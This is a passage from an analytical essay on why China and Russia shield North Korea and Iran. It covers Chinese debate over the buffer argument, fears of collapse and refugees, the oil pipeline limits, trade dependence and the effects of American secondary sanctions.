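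Deng Yuwen made the best-known case for ending the alliance. He was deputy editor of *Study Times*, a journal of the Central Party School, which trains rising officials. In February 2013, two weeks after North Korea's third nuclear test, he argued in the *Financial Times* that China should give up on Pyongyang and press for unification. Daily NK, a Seoul news site, quoted him as saying that the North was no longer a useful ally, was unable or unwilling to reform, and was pulling away from Beijing.

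In *China-NK relations and information asymmetry*, Lee (2016) reports learning over lunch with Deng that he was not speaking for China's leadership, though many foreigners assumed that a man in his position must be. Several Chinese outlets had rejected his article, and the foreign ministry learned of it when it was published. The ministry complained to Deng's employer, which soon fired him. Deng told Lee that he had never expected Beijing to take his advice, because its leaders thought the public's anger at North Korea ignored the national interest.

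Shen Zhihua, China's best-known historian of the Korean War, went further in a March 2017 lecture, calling North Korea a "latent enemy" and South Korea a possible friend. *Shen Zhihua*, a summary of the lecture by the research firm China Policy, explains his reasoning. He argued that China needs quiet borders to develop. North Korea sought the bomb after it lost Soviet and Chinese nuclear protection and felt betrayed by China's recognition of the South in 1992, so it will keep testing. Each test gives the United States a pretext to bring ships, exercises and missile defenses closer to China. Shen wanted Beijing to support peaceful unification on Seoul's terms. He thought the refugees would be manageable and trade would revive China's northeast.

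Later that year Jia called for talks with Washington and Seoul about a possible crisis in North Korea. Liu and Zhou reported in the *South China Morning Post* that some analysts thought such public discussion of the subject was rare. Jia also thought modern warfare had made the buffer obsolete. According to China Policy's *Debating North Korea* (2017), Zhu Zhihua, a little-known scholar in Zhejiang province, then accused Jia of echoing the United States and suggested that the authorities examine his political background. Jia replied that scholars should not be treated as suspects, and the editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* took his side.

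Defenders of the alliance give different reasons. Li Dunqiu, a former government specialist on Korea, holds that abandoning the North would give the United States an advantage. Wang Hongguang, a retired general, attacked him for this in 2014, writing that China was not North Korea's savior. Cao Shigong, another Korea specialist, sees the North as a buffer but opposes recognizing it as a nuclear state. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University defends the alliance on grounds other than the buffer. He argues that if the North will keep its weapons whatever China does, China can choose only whether its nuclear neighbor is friendly or hostile.

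Beijing's treatment of the critics has varied with its relations with Pyongyang. In 2004 the authorities closed a policy magazine that had printed an essay critical of the North, according to The New York Times' *Criticism of Beijing's North Korea Policy Comes From Unlikely Place* (2017). Deng lost his job in 2013. When another scholar, Yang Junfeng, also urged China to abandon its North Korean "liability" in 2014, the Party was tightening discipline in universities, according to Sino-NK's *Over the Line* (2015). Shen fared better in 2017, when China was voting for harsh sanctions. State media ignored his lecture and nationalists accused him of selling out an ally, but the text was still on his research center's website weeks later.

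The debate shrank after relations with Pyongyang improved in 2018. Of the 20 Chinese articles that York and Ze reviewed, only six appeared after that year, and those were published abroad or online, or focused mainly on the nuclear issue. Scholars told York and Ze that research on North Korea was no longer encouraged, and some refused even an anonymous survey. Their silence is evidence of what they can safely publish, but it doesn't show that they have come to accept the buffer argument or that officials ever abandoned it.

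### Whether the bomb brings American forces closer

Shen's point about pretexts is the hardest for defenders of the buffer to answer. They value North Korea because it keeps American power at a distance, but its weapons have helped bring THAAD to South Korea, bombers to the skies over Korea, and Japan into closer military cooperation with Seoul and Washington. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University calls THAAD a direct result of the North Korean deadlock. Yin Zhuo, of a Chinese navy research center, has warned that Washington might even let South Korea and Japan build nuclear weapons. If the critics are right, North Korea is already causing some of the harm to China that a buffer should prevent.

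Beijing blames American policy for tension on the peninsula. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island, and China first responded by criticizing the military exercises that Washington and Seoul held afterwards. Analysts in Beijing told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that the United States was using the North as an excuse for a buildup aimed at China. In the 2025 survey, 14 of the 18 experts named the United States as the greatest threat to peace on the peninsula and five named North Korea, with some naming more than one country.

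Even if that is true, the excuse lasts only as long as North Korea keeps providing it. Events in 2018 partly support both sides. North Korea stopped testing and President Trump suspended large exercises with South Korea, so at least some American military activity depended on the North's behavior. THAAD stayed in place, as one would expect from Beijing's account. China's conduct suggests that it partly accepts the critics' point. According to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, American bomber flights and missile-defense deployments helped persuade Beijing to agree to limited sanctions, although they also deepened its suspicion of Washington.

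A different defense assumes that the Americans will stay. In Feltman, Whetsell and colleagues' *Stabilizer or spoiler?*, a 2025 exchange among American specialists, Jennifer Hong Whetsell and Randall Schriver argue that Beijing would most like US forces to leave Korea. If they stay, it would like the North to cause just enough trouble to keep them occupied there and unavailable for a conflict with China elsewhere. North Korea would then be a useful distraction only if its provocations stayed small, and China has had little success in keeping them small.

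### Russia's smaller stake

Russia's border with North Korea follows the Tumen River for about 17 kilometers, compared with roughly 1,300 for China's. The port of Vladivostok is about 130 kilometers from the border, so Moscow would have some reason to dislike an American base in the far northeast of Korea. But it already faces American forces across the Pacific in Alaska and across the Sea of Japan.

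Moscow also risked far less in the Korean War. Soviet pilots flew over the North in Chinese uniforms, under orders not to speak Russian on the radio, because Stalin did not want a war with the United States. About 72,000 Soviet personnel took part in total, and 299 died, according to figures Li cites.

The best evidence that Russia does not consider the buffer vital is that it let the Soviet Union's defense treaty with North Korea lapse in 1996 and did not sign another until 2024, while China kept its own treaty throughout. Moscow has a more lasting interest in limiting American influence in Northeast Asia, which requires a government in Pyongyang that will not side with Washington. Brookings notes that closer ties between Russia and North Korea can weaken American dominance of Korean diplomacy. These ties also worry Beijing because they make Pyongyang more independent and give Washington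 another argument for drawing Japan and South Korea together.

### The buffer in an age of long-range missiles

The main American base in South Korea, Camp Humphreys, is a little under 1,000 kilometers from Beijing. An American base on the Yalu would be a little under 700 kilometers away. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly about 1,600 kilometers, so Beijing is within range even with the buffer, which would add about 20 minutes to the missile's flight. Pollack reports that Chinese "modernists" think China is a buffer for North Korea, through its money and diplomatic support, rather than the other way around.

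North Korea still keeps American ground troops and short-range sensors away from China's border, which could matter in a war over Taiwan. Shen Dingli (2006), in *North Korea's Strategic Significance to China*, called Taiwan and North Korea "intrinsically linked" in Chinese strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding China's North Korea Policy* describes the underlying fear that American troops in Korea would already be near China's border during a showdown in the Taiwan Strait. China would then have to guard a land border in the northeast while it fought at sea in the south. This is the best remaining military case for the buffer, but it depends on assumptions about Korean unification and American basing. An agreement to keep American troops in the south of Korea would address much of the concern.

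Such an agreement would not change North Korea's political value to China. Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks the buffer's military value is debatable but considers the survival of the North Korean government politically important to Beijing. Its fall might lead Chinese citizens to question their own one-party state, especially since China lost so many lives saving it. Chinese leaders had also watched Myanmar, once almost wholly dependent on China, turn toward the West. The alliance has also had supporters in the Chinese army, which distrusts American power and remembers fighting beside the North Koreans.

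The government has some control over that memory. Sino-NK's *Remembering 'the most Lovable People'* (2025) traces the history of a famous 1951 essay praising the Chinese volunteers in Korea. The essay was removed from schoolbooks in 2001. When people tried to restore it in 2014, while Xi Jinping was courting Seoul, a former education official said it did not suit the current situation in Northeast Asia. It returned in 2021, after relations with Washington had soured, and Chinese studios have released at least eight feature films about the war since 2020. The war's political weight therefore depends partly on Beijing's foreign policy, and the government could play down the war again if it wanted to distance itself from Pyongyang.

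York and Ze argue that any reduction of US forces in South Korea should be conditional on China pressing the North into a regional security agreement with penalties for violations. China's response to such an offer would help separate its military motive from its political one. A Chinese government worried mainly about American troops would have good reason to accept. If it believed the offer and still refused, it would probably be protecting the government in Pyongyang for other reasons.

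## Fear of collapse: refugees, loose weapons and the limit on pressure

A North Korean collapse would be dangerous for China even if American troops stayed where they are. Chinese officials worry that harsher sanctions would cause shortages, that shortages would cause the government to lose control of the country, and that hungry people would then cross the Yalu and Tumen rivers into China. The nuclear weapons might be left without reliable guards, and Chinese, American and South Korean troops might all enter the country to secure them. The step from shortages to collapse matters most for sanctions policy but has the least evidence behind it.

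### From shortage to collapse

North Korea has lived through a worse shortage than sanctions have ever caused. Estimates of deaths in the famine of the mid-1990s range from the 220,000 that the government acknowledged to 3.5 million, though several scholars doubt the higher figure, according to a 2013 RAND study by Bruce Bennett. The government survived the famine, although the U.S. Committee for Refugees' *World Refugee Survey 2002* mentions rebellions and protests in the northeastern provinces, where the government reportedly blocked food aid.

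The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 had milder effects, at least on ordinary markets. Fuel prices swung wildly in 2018 but had fallen close to their old level by the following February, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Kang Mijin, a reporter who fled the North in 2009, told the newspaper that people there remembered surviving on weeds in the 1990s and did not think things were heading that way again. The Cato Institute found that rice prices and exchange rates had stayed fairly steady. It adds that Kim Jong Un mainly asked for sanctions relief at his 2019 summit with Trump, so the sanctions were presumably hurting the state's own income.

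Bennett's scenario for a collapse starts with Kim's assassination rather than with hunger. No successor is ready, and senior officials split into factions that fight over food and territory. Sanctions could make this more likely by leaving Kim less money to reward his followers, but that is hard to show. Bennett warned in 2013 that the government could fall within months or years, and Kim is still in power thirteen years later.

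### How many people would cross

There is much better evidence that hunger drives people into China, as it did in the 1990s while the North Korean state was still working. *North Korea* (Robinson 2010), a paper on migration, dates the peak of the crossings to 1998 or 1999, a year or more after the worst of the famine. Some of those who crossed carried food home and came back for more. Others hid in China, so nobody has a firm count.

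| Date | North Koreans in China | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About 75,000 | Robinson |
| 2000 | 75,000 to 125,000 | US State Department |
| End of 2001 | 10,000 to 500,000, with most aid groups saying 300,000 | Range collected by the U.S. Committee for Refugees |
| 2006 | 30,000 to 50,000 | US State Department |
| 2009 | About 10,000 | Robinson |

Robinson's figure for 1998 is about a third of one percent of North Korea's population. Robinson attributes the later decline to tighter border security, onward migration to South Korea and lower expectations about life in China, not to better living conditions in the North.

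Estimates of how many people would flee a collapse vary even more. In 2007 the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, put the number at up to 3 million. Robinson takes this as a total, with most people going to South Korea, while Bennett takes it as the number heading south and expects even more to try to enter China. Shen Dingli, the Shanghai scholar, had in mind tens or hundreds of thousands, according to The Dish's *How China Sees North Korea* (2013). Much would depend on the border with the South, which is full of landmines. If Seoul kept it shut, more people would go north.

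China has coped with refugee numbers like Shen's before, but never with anything like 3 million. *Flood Across the Border* (Thompson and Freeman 2009) describes how China took in nearly 300,000 refugees from Vietnam, mostly in the late 1970s, when it was far poorer. The refugees overwhelmed the small border towns at first, and resettling them took almost a decade. But they were ethnic Chinese, most spoke a Chinese dialect, and the government could send them to state farms that no longer exist in that form. In 2009 China also sheltered more than 30,000 people from Myanmar, many of them ethnic Chinese too.

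Most North Korean refugees would arrive in Yanbian, a sensitive area across the Tumen River. The river is less than 12 meters wide at some points and freezes for months. Yanbian is a Korean autonomous prefecture in Jilin province, and some South Korean nationalists claim it as Korean land. About 38 percent of its people were ethnic Koreans in 2009. Armed North Korean soldiers had already raided villages there. Local officials talked to Thompson and Freeman more about crime, jobs and trade than about nuclear weapons.

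Flight could also help cause a collapse. Norbert Vollertsen, a German doctor who had worked in North Korea, wanted China to open refugee camps so that activists could spread the news and "create a flood", according to *China and North Korean "Refugees"* (McCarthy 2002). Robinson doubts that migration alone would bring the government down. Beijing nevertheless classes North Koreans who cross without permission as economic migrants and sends them back, although many face severe punishment. According to Cohen (2016), China defends this policy as essential to its own security and the peninsula's stability.

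### Loose weapons and rival armies

No nuclear-armed state has collapsed into civil war. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. Its army held together, and Russia had collected the weapons from its neighbors by 1996, though thieves stole small amounts of nuclear material. Bennett expects a collapse to go much worse in North Korea, where a faction might use a weapon, sell it or bargain with it. The government has spread its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among many sites, and outsiders have not found them all.

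The danger of loose weapons grows with the arsenal. A collapse in 2006 would have released perhaps a handful of bombs, but by 2026 even the low estimate of the arsenal was 57. China has delayed a confrontation to avoid a collapse, which has made a future collapse more dangerous and given China still more reason to delay.

The search for weapons is also the most likely reason for foreign armies to meet. Bennett argued in The World's *North Korea collapse inevitable, new report says* (2016) that American troops would want to reach the sites north of Pyongyang quickly, and that this could push China to get there first. The Korea Times' *NK collapse may trigger Sino-US war* (2012) cited a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that found a high likelihood of confrontations between American and Chinese forces.

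Chinese officers have described plans that would put their troops on such a course. Oriana Skylar Mastro, then at Georgetown University, interviewed officers, officials and scholars in Beijing and Shanghai for a U.S. Institute of Peace brief (2017). She reports plans to seal the border, which might involve moving at least 50 kilometers into North Korea, and to go at least 100 kilometers in to secure nuclear weapons and material. One officer asked her, "Why should the United States be there but not us?" Yongbyon is roughly 100 kilometers from the border, and the enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, is farther south.

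### The camps in Jilin

In December 2017 a document from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, appeared on Chinese social media. It said Changbai county in Jilin, across the Yalu from the North Korean city of Hyesan, planned five refugee sites because of tension on the border. The company had gone to test the phone signal there. Defense One's *China May Be Preparing Refugee Sites in Case of a Korean War* (2017) reports that Radio Free Asia dated the document 7 July, three days after North Korea's first test of an intercontinental missile.

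The document supports only a county's plan and a signal test, but some news reports went further. NDTV, relaying The Guardian, described China as building a network of camps, and ChinaFile's *Fearing the Worst, China Plans Refugee Camps on North Korean Border* described construction under way. According to *China Is Planning to Build 5 Camps for North Korean Refugees* (Chan, 2017), the foreign ministry said it was unaware of the reports but did not deny them. The sites would have held thousands of people, which is too few to prepare for the arrival of millions.

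Older evidence also suggests that China has planned for a North Korean crisis. It treats these plans as a state secret, but Thompson and Freeman cite an unpublished 1998 agreement with Pyongyang under which people who cross because of a natural disaster do not count as illegal. They describe fences along parts of the border from 2006, alarms and cameras in border villages, and rapid-response teams in 38 villages. They think that in a total collapse, China might put camps on the North Korean side so that fewer people would reach the river.

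### Whether the fear is overstated

The pandemic showed that two working governments can seal the border between China and North Korea. Most North Koreans who reach South Korea travel through China, and South Korea's unification ministry counted 1,047 arrivals in 2019 but only 63 in 2021. Chinese travel controls explain part of the fall, but North Korea closed its side first, in January 2020, and that August it ordered guards to shoot anyone who entered a strip along the frontier without permission. The pandemic is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for skeptics' claim that China could simply shut the border, because after a collapse only China would have a working government to enforce the closure.

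China would then have to hold about 1,300 kilometers of river and mountain border by itself. Bob Collins, a former US Defense Department analyst, told Quartz that feeding and sheltering the troops would be a huge challenge, and that a zone inside North Korea would mean supplying refugees as well. Russia would have a much easier job because its border with North Korea is only 17 kilometers long.

Mastro concluded from her interviews that China was unlikely to fight for Kim, had become more confident in its army, and cared about nuclear security and the future of Korea as well as refugees. In *Conflict and Chaos on the Korean Peninsula* (2018), she argued that Chinese forces could help secure or destroy the North's weapons. If China can manage a collapse, it has less reason to prop Kim up.

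But planning for a collapse does not mean that China would welcome one. Mastro herself writes that North Korean instability is among the last things China wants. Chinese troops might have to fight North Korean ones, and Beijing could not be sure of controlling what came next. The interviews also date from a low point in relations, before Kim and Xi began meeting in 2018. They are good evidence that China would not fight to defend Kim, but weaker evidence that it would risk his fall. Fears that China could not cope with a few hundred thousand refugees are probably overstated, but refugees arriving during a civil war, with nuclear weapons missing and American troops moving north, would be a much more serious problem.

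### What the oil limits show

Oil shows most clearly how far Beijing will go in pressing North Korea. Crude reaches the North mainly through a 30-kilometer pipeline from the Chinese city of Dandong. When the Council limited the North's oil in September 2017, it froze crude at its existing level, an estimated 4 million barrels a year, according to the BOE Report (2017). In November, after another long-range missile test, Trump telephoned Xi to ask him to cut off the oil. Resolution 2397, adopted in December, kept the same limit and also expressed it as 525,000 tons. The Express Tribune's *China reluctant to cut off oil to North Korea* (2017) notes that China's state oil company had put the pipeline's capacity at 520,000 tonnes in 2015, so on paper the limit allowed China to keep the pipeline full.

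By contrast, the sanctions limited refined fuel imports to 500,000 barrels. Imports in 2016 were 4.5 million barrels, according to a US figure cited in Inquirer's *UN Security Council imposes new sanctions on North Korea*. Legal imports of crude and refined oil combined would fall from about 8.5 million barrels to 4.5 million. These figures are rough. China had published no data on its oil exports to the North since 2014, and another US agency's estimate of the North's entire consumption works out at only about 5.5 million barrels a year.

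*Sanctions on North Korean Oil Imports* (Hayes and von Hippel, 2017) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much an oil cutoff would hurt North Korea. Hayes and von Hippel estimated that the army used about a third of the country's oil and had stocks for a year of routine use or a month of war. Civilians could save close to 500,000 tonnes a year by rationing gasoline, running trucks on wood or charcoal, and replacing kerosene lamps. This would more than cover the loss of half the crude that China supplied, but people would have to walk or push buses, farmers would have less diesel to irrigate rice, and hunger would spread. Even so, Hayes and von Hippel expected North Koreans to endure it without unrest.

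Their conclusions do not extend to a full cutoff. By their figures, more than a million tonnes of civilian demand might be exposed, about twice what civilians could save, and the army's stocks would eventually run out. Zhao (2017), in *Why an Oil Embargo Won't Stop North Korea*, expected the government to become unstable slowly and to lash out before it gave in, perhaps by firing missiles toward Guam. The weapons programs, which have priority for fuel, would hardly be affected at first. A full cutoff would therefore expose China to these risks without quickly advancing disarmament.

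China may also spare the pipeline to avoid making an enemy of North Korea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, sweeping sanctions could turn North Korea into China's direct enemy, with nuclear weapons that can reach Chinese cities. Wang Peng, a Korea specialist at a Chinese think tank, told AFP in a report carried by The Express Tribune that a cutoff would "utterly destroy ties". This worry would lead China to spare the pipeline even if it thought Kim's rule was perfectly secure, so the oil limits show that Chinese pressure has a ceiling but don't establish the reason for it.

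China may once have tested an oil cutoff. In early 2003, as North Korea was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, oil stopped flowing for three days. Dawn's *China 'snubs' North Korea* (2003), a reprinted American report, cited diplomatic sources who linked the stoppage to a warning from Wang Yi, then a vice foreign minister. Wang had reportedly told his North Korean visitor that China might drop its opposition to sanctions. The official explanation was a technical problem. Accounts also differ on the date. Mail & Guardian's *China cuts oil supply to North Korea* (2003) put the stoppage in early March, after a missile test. According to Derbyshire's *Will China Help With Nk?*, a Japanese newspaper put it in February and mentioned repairs.

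Two years later an American envoy, Christopher Hill, asked China for another "technical" interruption. A Chinese official, Yang Xiyu, replied that stopping the flow would damage the pipeline because the crude is full of wax, according to China Daily's *China rejects request to cut off N. Korea oil* (2005). The excuse had some technical basis. Company engineers wrote in 2011 that the flow could safely stop for eight hours in summer and two in winter, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *30 km Friendship Pipeline a Bone of Contention*. Those limits make a deliberate three-day stop in winter look reckless. Either China took that risk in 2003 and Yang was exaggerating, or the stoppage was a real fault that diplomats took for a message.

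North Korea joined talks in Beijing that April, but the US invasion of Iraq in March gave Kim Jong Il a stronger reason to talk. Even if the stoppage was a signal, it was deniable and far too brief to drain the army's stocks. It is weak evidence that China will use oil to coerce North Korea, and no evidence that China would risk the government's survival.

### How weakness becomes leverage

A client whose fall would hurt its patron can refuse the patron's demands because it knows the patron will hesitate to carry out its threats. If a cutoff has a 20 percent chance of winning disarmament and a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse, the patron gains from it, leaving aside other harms, only if the benefit of disarmament is more than half as large as the harm from a collapse. If the client becomes less stable and the chance of collapse rises to 20 percent, the patron's threat becomes harder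 to believe, because the benefit of disarmament would have to exceed the full harm from a collapse.

In December 2013, Kim Jong Un executed his uncle by marriage, Jang Song-thaek, who was known for his close ties to China. According to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the execution made Chinese officials doubt that the North Korean government would last, and so made them more reluctant to punish it. By May 2014 they were calling it stable again, but they still shielded it from tougher sanctions. If they no longer feared collapse, that fear cannot fully explain why they kept protecting the government.

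North Korea could also deliberately threaten China with an influx of refugees. Thompson and Freeman compare this with the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when Cuba let about 125,000 people leave for Florida, including some from prisons and mental hospitals. They know of no such case on the Chinese border, though Robinson thinks Pyongyang probably let people leave in 1998 to relieve hunger. An exodus is a more credible threat than a deliberate collapse because Kim could survive an exodus.

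This leverage protects Kim only from measures that might topple him. If he seemed too weak, China might look for a successor. The leverage depends on what Beijing believes, so it could persist even if Hayes and von Hippel are right that North Korea would endure.

Little of this applies to Iran. It has no border with China and faces Russia only across the Caspian Sea, so refugees would go mainly to nearer countries such as Turkey and Iraq. Loose nuclear material is a more serious worry, because nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. But a thief could sell that uranium to almost anyone, so it endangers the United States as much as China or Russia. China and Russia agreed only to milder UN sanctions on Iran than on North Korea, and they now reject even those. If fear of refugees and border chaos were their main reason for protecting clients, they should have been readier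 to press Iran than North Korea.

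## How much trade, oil and arms sales explain

Commercial interests might explain China and Russia's leniency toward Iran, which fear of refugees cannot explain. Iran sells China oil at a discount and pays Russia to build nuclear reactors, and Chinese firms dominate trade with North Korea. According to this explanation, China and Russia weaken sanctions to protect these gains.

### Who depends on whom

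China accounts for 98.2 percent of North Korea's trade, according to figures from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, cited in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). Chinese customs recorded $2.74 billion in trade between the two countries in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). That was only about 0.04 percent of China's total goods trade. Trade reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, so the full-year total will probably pass the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic. It will still be far below the 2013 total of more than $6.5 billion.

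Oil from Iran matters more to China. Chinese customs has recorded none since 2022 because traders relabel it, mostly as Malaysian. China imported 1.3 million barrels a day of "Malaysian" crude in 2025, more than twice what Malaysia produces. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil* uses tanker tracking to put actual imports from Iran at 1.38 million barrels a day, or about 12 percent of China's crude imports. China took roughly 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026). EPRINC, a Washington energy research group, estimates that China's share was 30 to 50 percent before the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

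Russian officials put trade with Iran at about $4.8 billion in 2024, less than 1 percent of Russia's total. No reliable figure exists for Russia's trade with North Korea, since Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022. The KOTRA totals in Sputnik's *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026) leave only $56 million for North Korea's 2025 trade with all countries other than China, so they evidently miss most of what Russia sells, including fuel. Even so, Russia trades far less with North Korea than China does. In November 2026, satellite images showed lines of trucks at the New Yalu Bridge from China and only a handful of vehicles on the new road bridge from Russia.

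| Trade | Size | Share of patron's total | Share of client's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and North Korea, 2025 | $2.74 billion | About 0.04% | About 98% |
| Iranian crude to China, 2025 | 1.38 million barrels a day | About 12% of crude imports | About 90% of oil exports |
| Russia and Iran, 2024 | About $4.8 billion | Under 1% | Under 5% |

The 2025 oil figures are out of date. The truce between Washington and Tehran broke down within a month, and the US Navy resumed its blockade of Iranian ports in mid-July 2026. Iran's oil exports fell to zero in September (Reuters, *Gulf Oil Flows Rise to Average 81% of Pre-war Rate in September*, 2026). China still received about a third of the usual amount that month (Gornall, *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*, 2026), presumably from tankers that were already in Asia. By December a few new cargoes were getting out by land and sea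 (The Wall Street Journal, *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*, 2026).

### The American market

An obvious objection to the commercial explanation is that a Chinese government that cared only about money would have helped Washington disarm Iran and North Korea, since China earns far more from the United States. Trade between China and the United States came to about $560 billion in 2025, even after a year of tariff disputes. That is some 200 times China's trade with North Korea, and more than 13 times the $41 billion that EPRINC estimates Iran earned from all its oil customers.

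Beijing has never had to choose between trading with the United States and trading with North Korea. In September 2017 President Trump said he was considering ending all trade with any country doing business with North Korea, but this would have done enormous damage to the American economy, and he did not carry it out. China realistically risked losing only a small part of its American trade, though even half of one percent of that trade would be worth as much as all its trade with North Korea.

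The objection is much weaker for Russia, which has little American trade left to protect. American trade with Russia was more than $30 billion in 2010, when Moscow voted for the toughest UN sanctions on Iran. By 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine, it had shrunk to about $3.5 billion, less than Russia's trade with Iran.

### Border traders, small refiners and state companies

National totals can mislead because a policy that is bad for the country may suit an influential group. Firms in Liaoning and Jilin, the Chinese provinces bordering North Korea, are one such group. Many send materials into North Korea for cheap processing and bring back the finished goods. Processed feathers and down made up 44 percent of North Korea's exports in 2025, and wigs and false eyelashes are another large item. The business is important in border cities such as Dandong, but all of China's trade with North Korea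 equals only about 0.4 percent of the two provinces' combined output.

Some of these traders have had political connections. Ma Xiaohong, whose Dandong company did hundreds of millions of dollars of business with North Korea, sat in Liaoning's provincial legislature. Chinese police still opened an investigation in 2016, after American prosecutors gave Beijing evidence about her firm. In August 2017, when the Security Council banned North Korean seafood, customs officers at Hunchun in Jilin held loaded trucks at the border despite traders' protests. Local interests can keep smuggling going when Beijing is not paying attention, but in both these cases they lost once it decided to enforce sanctions.

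The main Chinese buyers of Iranian crude are "teapots", small private refineries concentrated in Shandong province. They have thin profit margins and less business abroad than the state oil companies, so they accept more risk for cheaper oil. The Center on Global Energy Policy cites a discount of $8 to $10 a barrel compared with similar crude from Oman. That saves $4 billion to $5 billion a year on 1.38 million barrels a day. EPRINC estimates a discount of only $2 to $4 against the Brent benchmark, which would reduce the saving to $1 billion to $2 billion.

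Either sum is large for the teapot refineries, but they are unlikely to dictate foreign policy. Beijing decides how much crude each may import, and in 2025 it raised the tariff on the fuel oil that many of them process when crude is scarce. If it wanted to stop the Iranian trade, it could cut the quotas of refineries that took part.

In Russia the most obvious interested party is Rosatom, the state nuclear company. It finished Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast, which joined the grid in 2011, and it has a contract worth about $10 billion for two more. UN sanctions Resolution 1737 exempted fuel and equipment for light-water reactors like Bushehr's after Russia insisted on protecting Rosatom's project.

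That exemption did not require Russia to protect the rest of Iran's nuclear program, and Rosatom had reasons to want the enrichment part closed. The company sells Bushehr its fuel and takes back the spent fuel, and it would lose Iran as a fuel customer if Iran enriched enough uranium for its own reactors. Rosatom also has a bigger market in Egypt, where it is building a plant worth about $30 billion.

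Arms exporters have gained even less from their governments' policy. China and Russia both voted for the 2010 arms embargo on Iran, and Russia then canceled a sale of S-300 air-defense missiles worth about $800 million. China's arms industry depends far more on Pakistan, which buys over half its exports. Russia has mostly been the buyer in its arms trade with North Korea since 2022, seeking ammunition for the war in Ukraine. The review commission also cites reports that, after American strikes on Iran began, China let two Iranian state-owned ships load sodium perchlorate, a chemical used to make rocket fuel, at a Chinese port. China cannot have earned much from such a cargo, so it is unlikely to have allowed it for profit.

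### Whether China could replace Iranian oil

In a crisis, Iranian oil may be worth more to China than the low price it pays. China imports over 70 percent of the oil it uses. More than 90 percent of those imports come by sea, and the US Navy could stop many of the shipments. China would then value a supplier that already defies Washington.

In early 2026, however, China had 1.2 billion barrels in storage, enough to cover all its imports for 104 days at the 2025 rate, or its imports from Iran alone for more than two years. Iranian oil also has a serious drawback as insurance, since most of it leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, which also carries oil from China's other Gulf suppliers.

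After the war began, China's crude imports fell to 8.1 million barrels a day in the second quarter of 2026, 32 percent less than in the first, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. In November they were still about two million barrels a day below their prewar level, according to *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (Brooks 2026), which attributes the whole gap to lost Iranian oil. But the gap is larger than China's purchases from Iran in 2025, so something else must account for part of it. Meanwhile, China's independent refiners agreed to buy up to 20 million barrels for October and November, much of it from Iraq. That is about a quarter of what Iran used to supply over two months. China has struggled to replace Iranian oil quickly, but it has managed without it.

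### Trade as support for the client

Defenders of the commercial explanation can also point out that trade keeps the client's government going. North Korea sold $469 million of goods abroad in 2025 and bought $2.66 billion, nearly all from China. Analysts think it covers the difference with payments from Russia, stolen cryptocurrency and the wages of workers abroad, and some Chinese goods may arrive on credit or as aid. Iran's government relies on its Chinese customers for cash. The US House Select Committee on China cites a projection that oil would supply nearly 35 percent of Iran's budget in 2025. If 90 percent of that oil revenue came from China, Chinese refiners would have funded almost a third of the budget.

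This point is correct, but it supports the regime-stability explanation. If Beijing permits the trade because the client's government needs it, Beijing is using trade to keep that government stable. Evidence that profit is the aim would have to show that China keeps trading when the client's survival is not at risk, or stops when the trade loses money.

### Secondary sanctions

American penalties on Chinese firms provide a better test. They make trade with the client state expensive for particular companies without changing the risk that its government will fall. If firms' profits drive Chinese policy, the policy should soften once those profits disappear.

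On 29 June 2017 the US Treasury proposed to shut the Bank of Dandong, a small lender on the North Korean border, out of the American financial system. The final order, issued that November, barred American banks from holding the accounts that the Bank of Dandong needed to make payments in dollars. The order was technically a measure against money laundering, but it worked like a secondary sanction and showed larger banks what they could lose. In September, before the order was final, news agencies reported that China's biggest banks were refusing new North Korean accounts and that the central bank had told them to. The banks and the state therefore changed course together, just after Beijing had voted for new UN sanctions, so the American threat may not have been the main cause.

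In March 2013 the United States blacklisted North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Beijing opposed UN sanctions on the bank, yet the state-owned Bank of China closed the North Korean bank's account that May. According to Fortune (2026), Beijing habitually denounces American sanctions as illegitimate but quietly lets its largest companies comply so they can keep their access to American finance.

The trade then moves to firms with less to lose. In 2012, Washington cut off the Bank of Kunlun, which a Chinese state oil company controls, for handling Iranian payments. The bank kept handling them for years. It had already lost its dollar business, so it had little to fear from further American threats. The oil trade shifted in the same way after 2018, as state companies withdrew and the independent refineries known as teapots took over.

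The United States began to sanction the teapots themselves in 2025, blacklisting four that year. The main port operator in Shandong banned tankers on the American blacklist, but Iranian crude kept arriving, according to Energy Intelligence's *China’s Iranian Crude Imports See Strong Rebound* (2025). Iran International, a broadcaster critical of Tehran, reported from tanker data that deliveries to China fell by only 7 percent over the year. But the sanctions did make the oil harder to sell. By January 2026 deliveries were down to 1.13 million barrels a day, and more than 170 million barrels sat unsold on tankers.

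In April 2026 the Treasury blacklisted a much bigger refiner, Hengli Petrochemical's plant in Dalian. On 2 May China's commerce ministry ordered Chinese firms not to comply with the sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refineries. This was the first use of China's rules against foreign sanctions, according to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026). A Chinese bank would now be breaking Chinese law if it dropped Hengli, but might lose access to dollars if it didn't. The timing suggests that commerce mattered, because Beijing had tolerated the sanctions on the smaller refineries and acted when Washington sanctioned a large company. But the order also came shortly before Trump was due to visit China, when a show of defiance was diplomatically useful.

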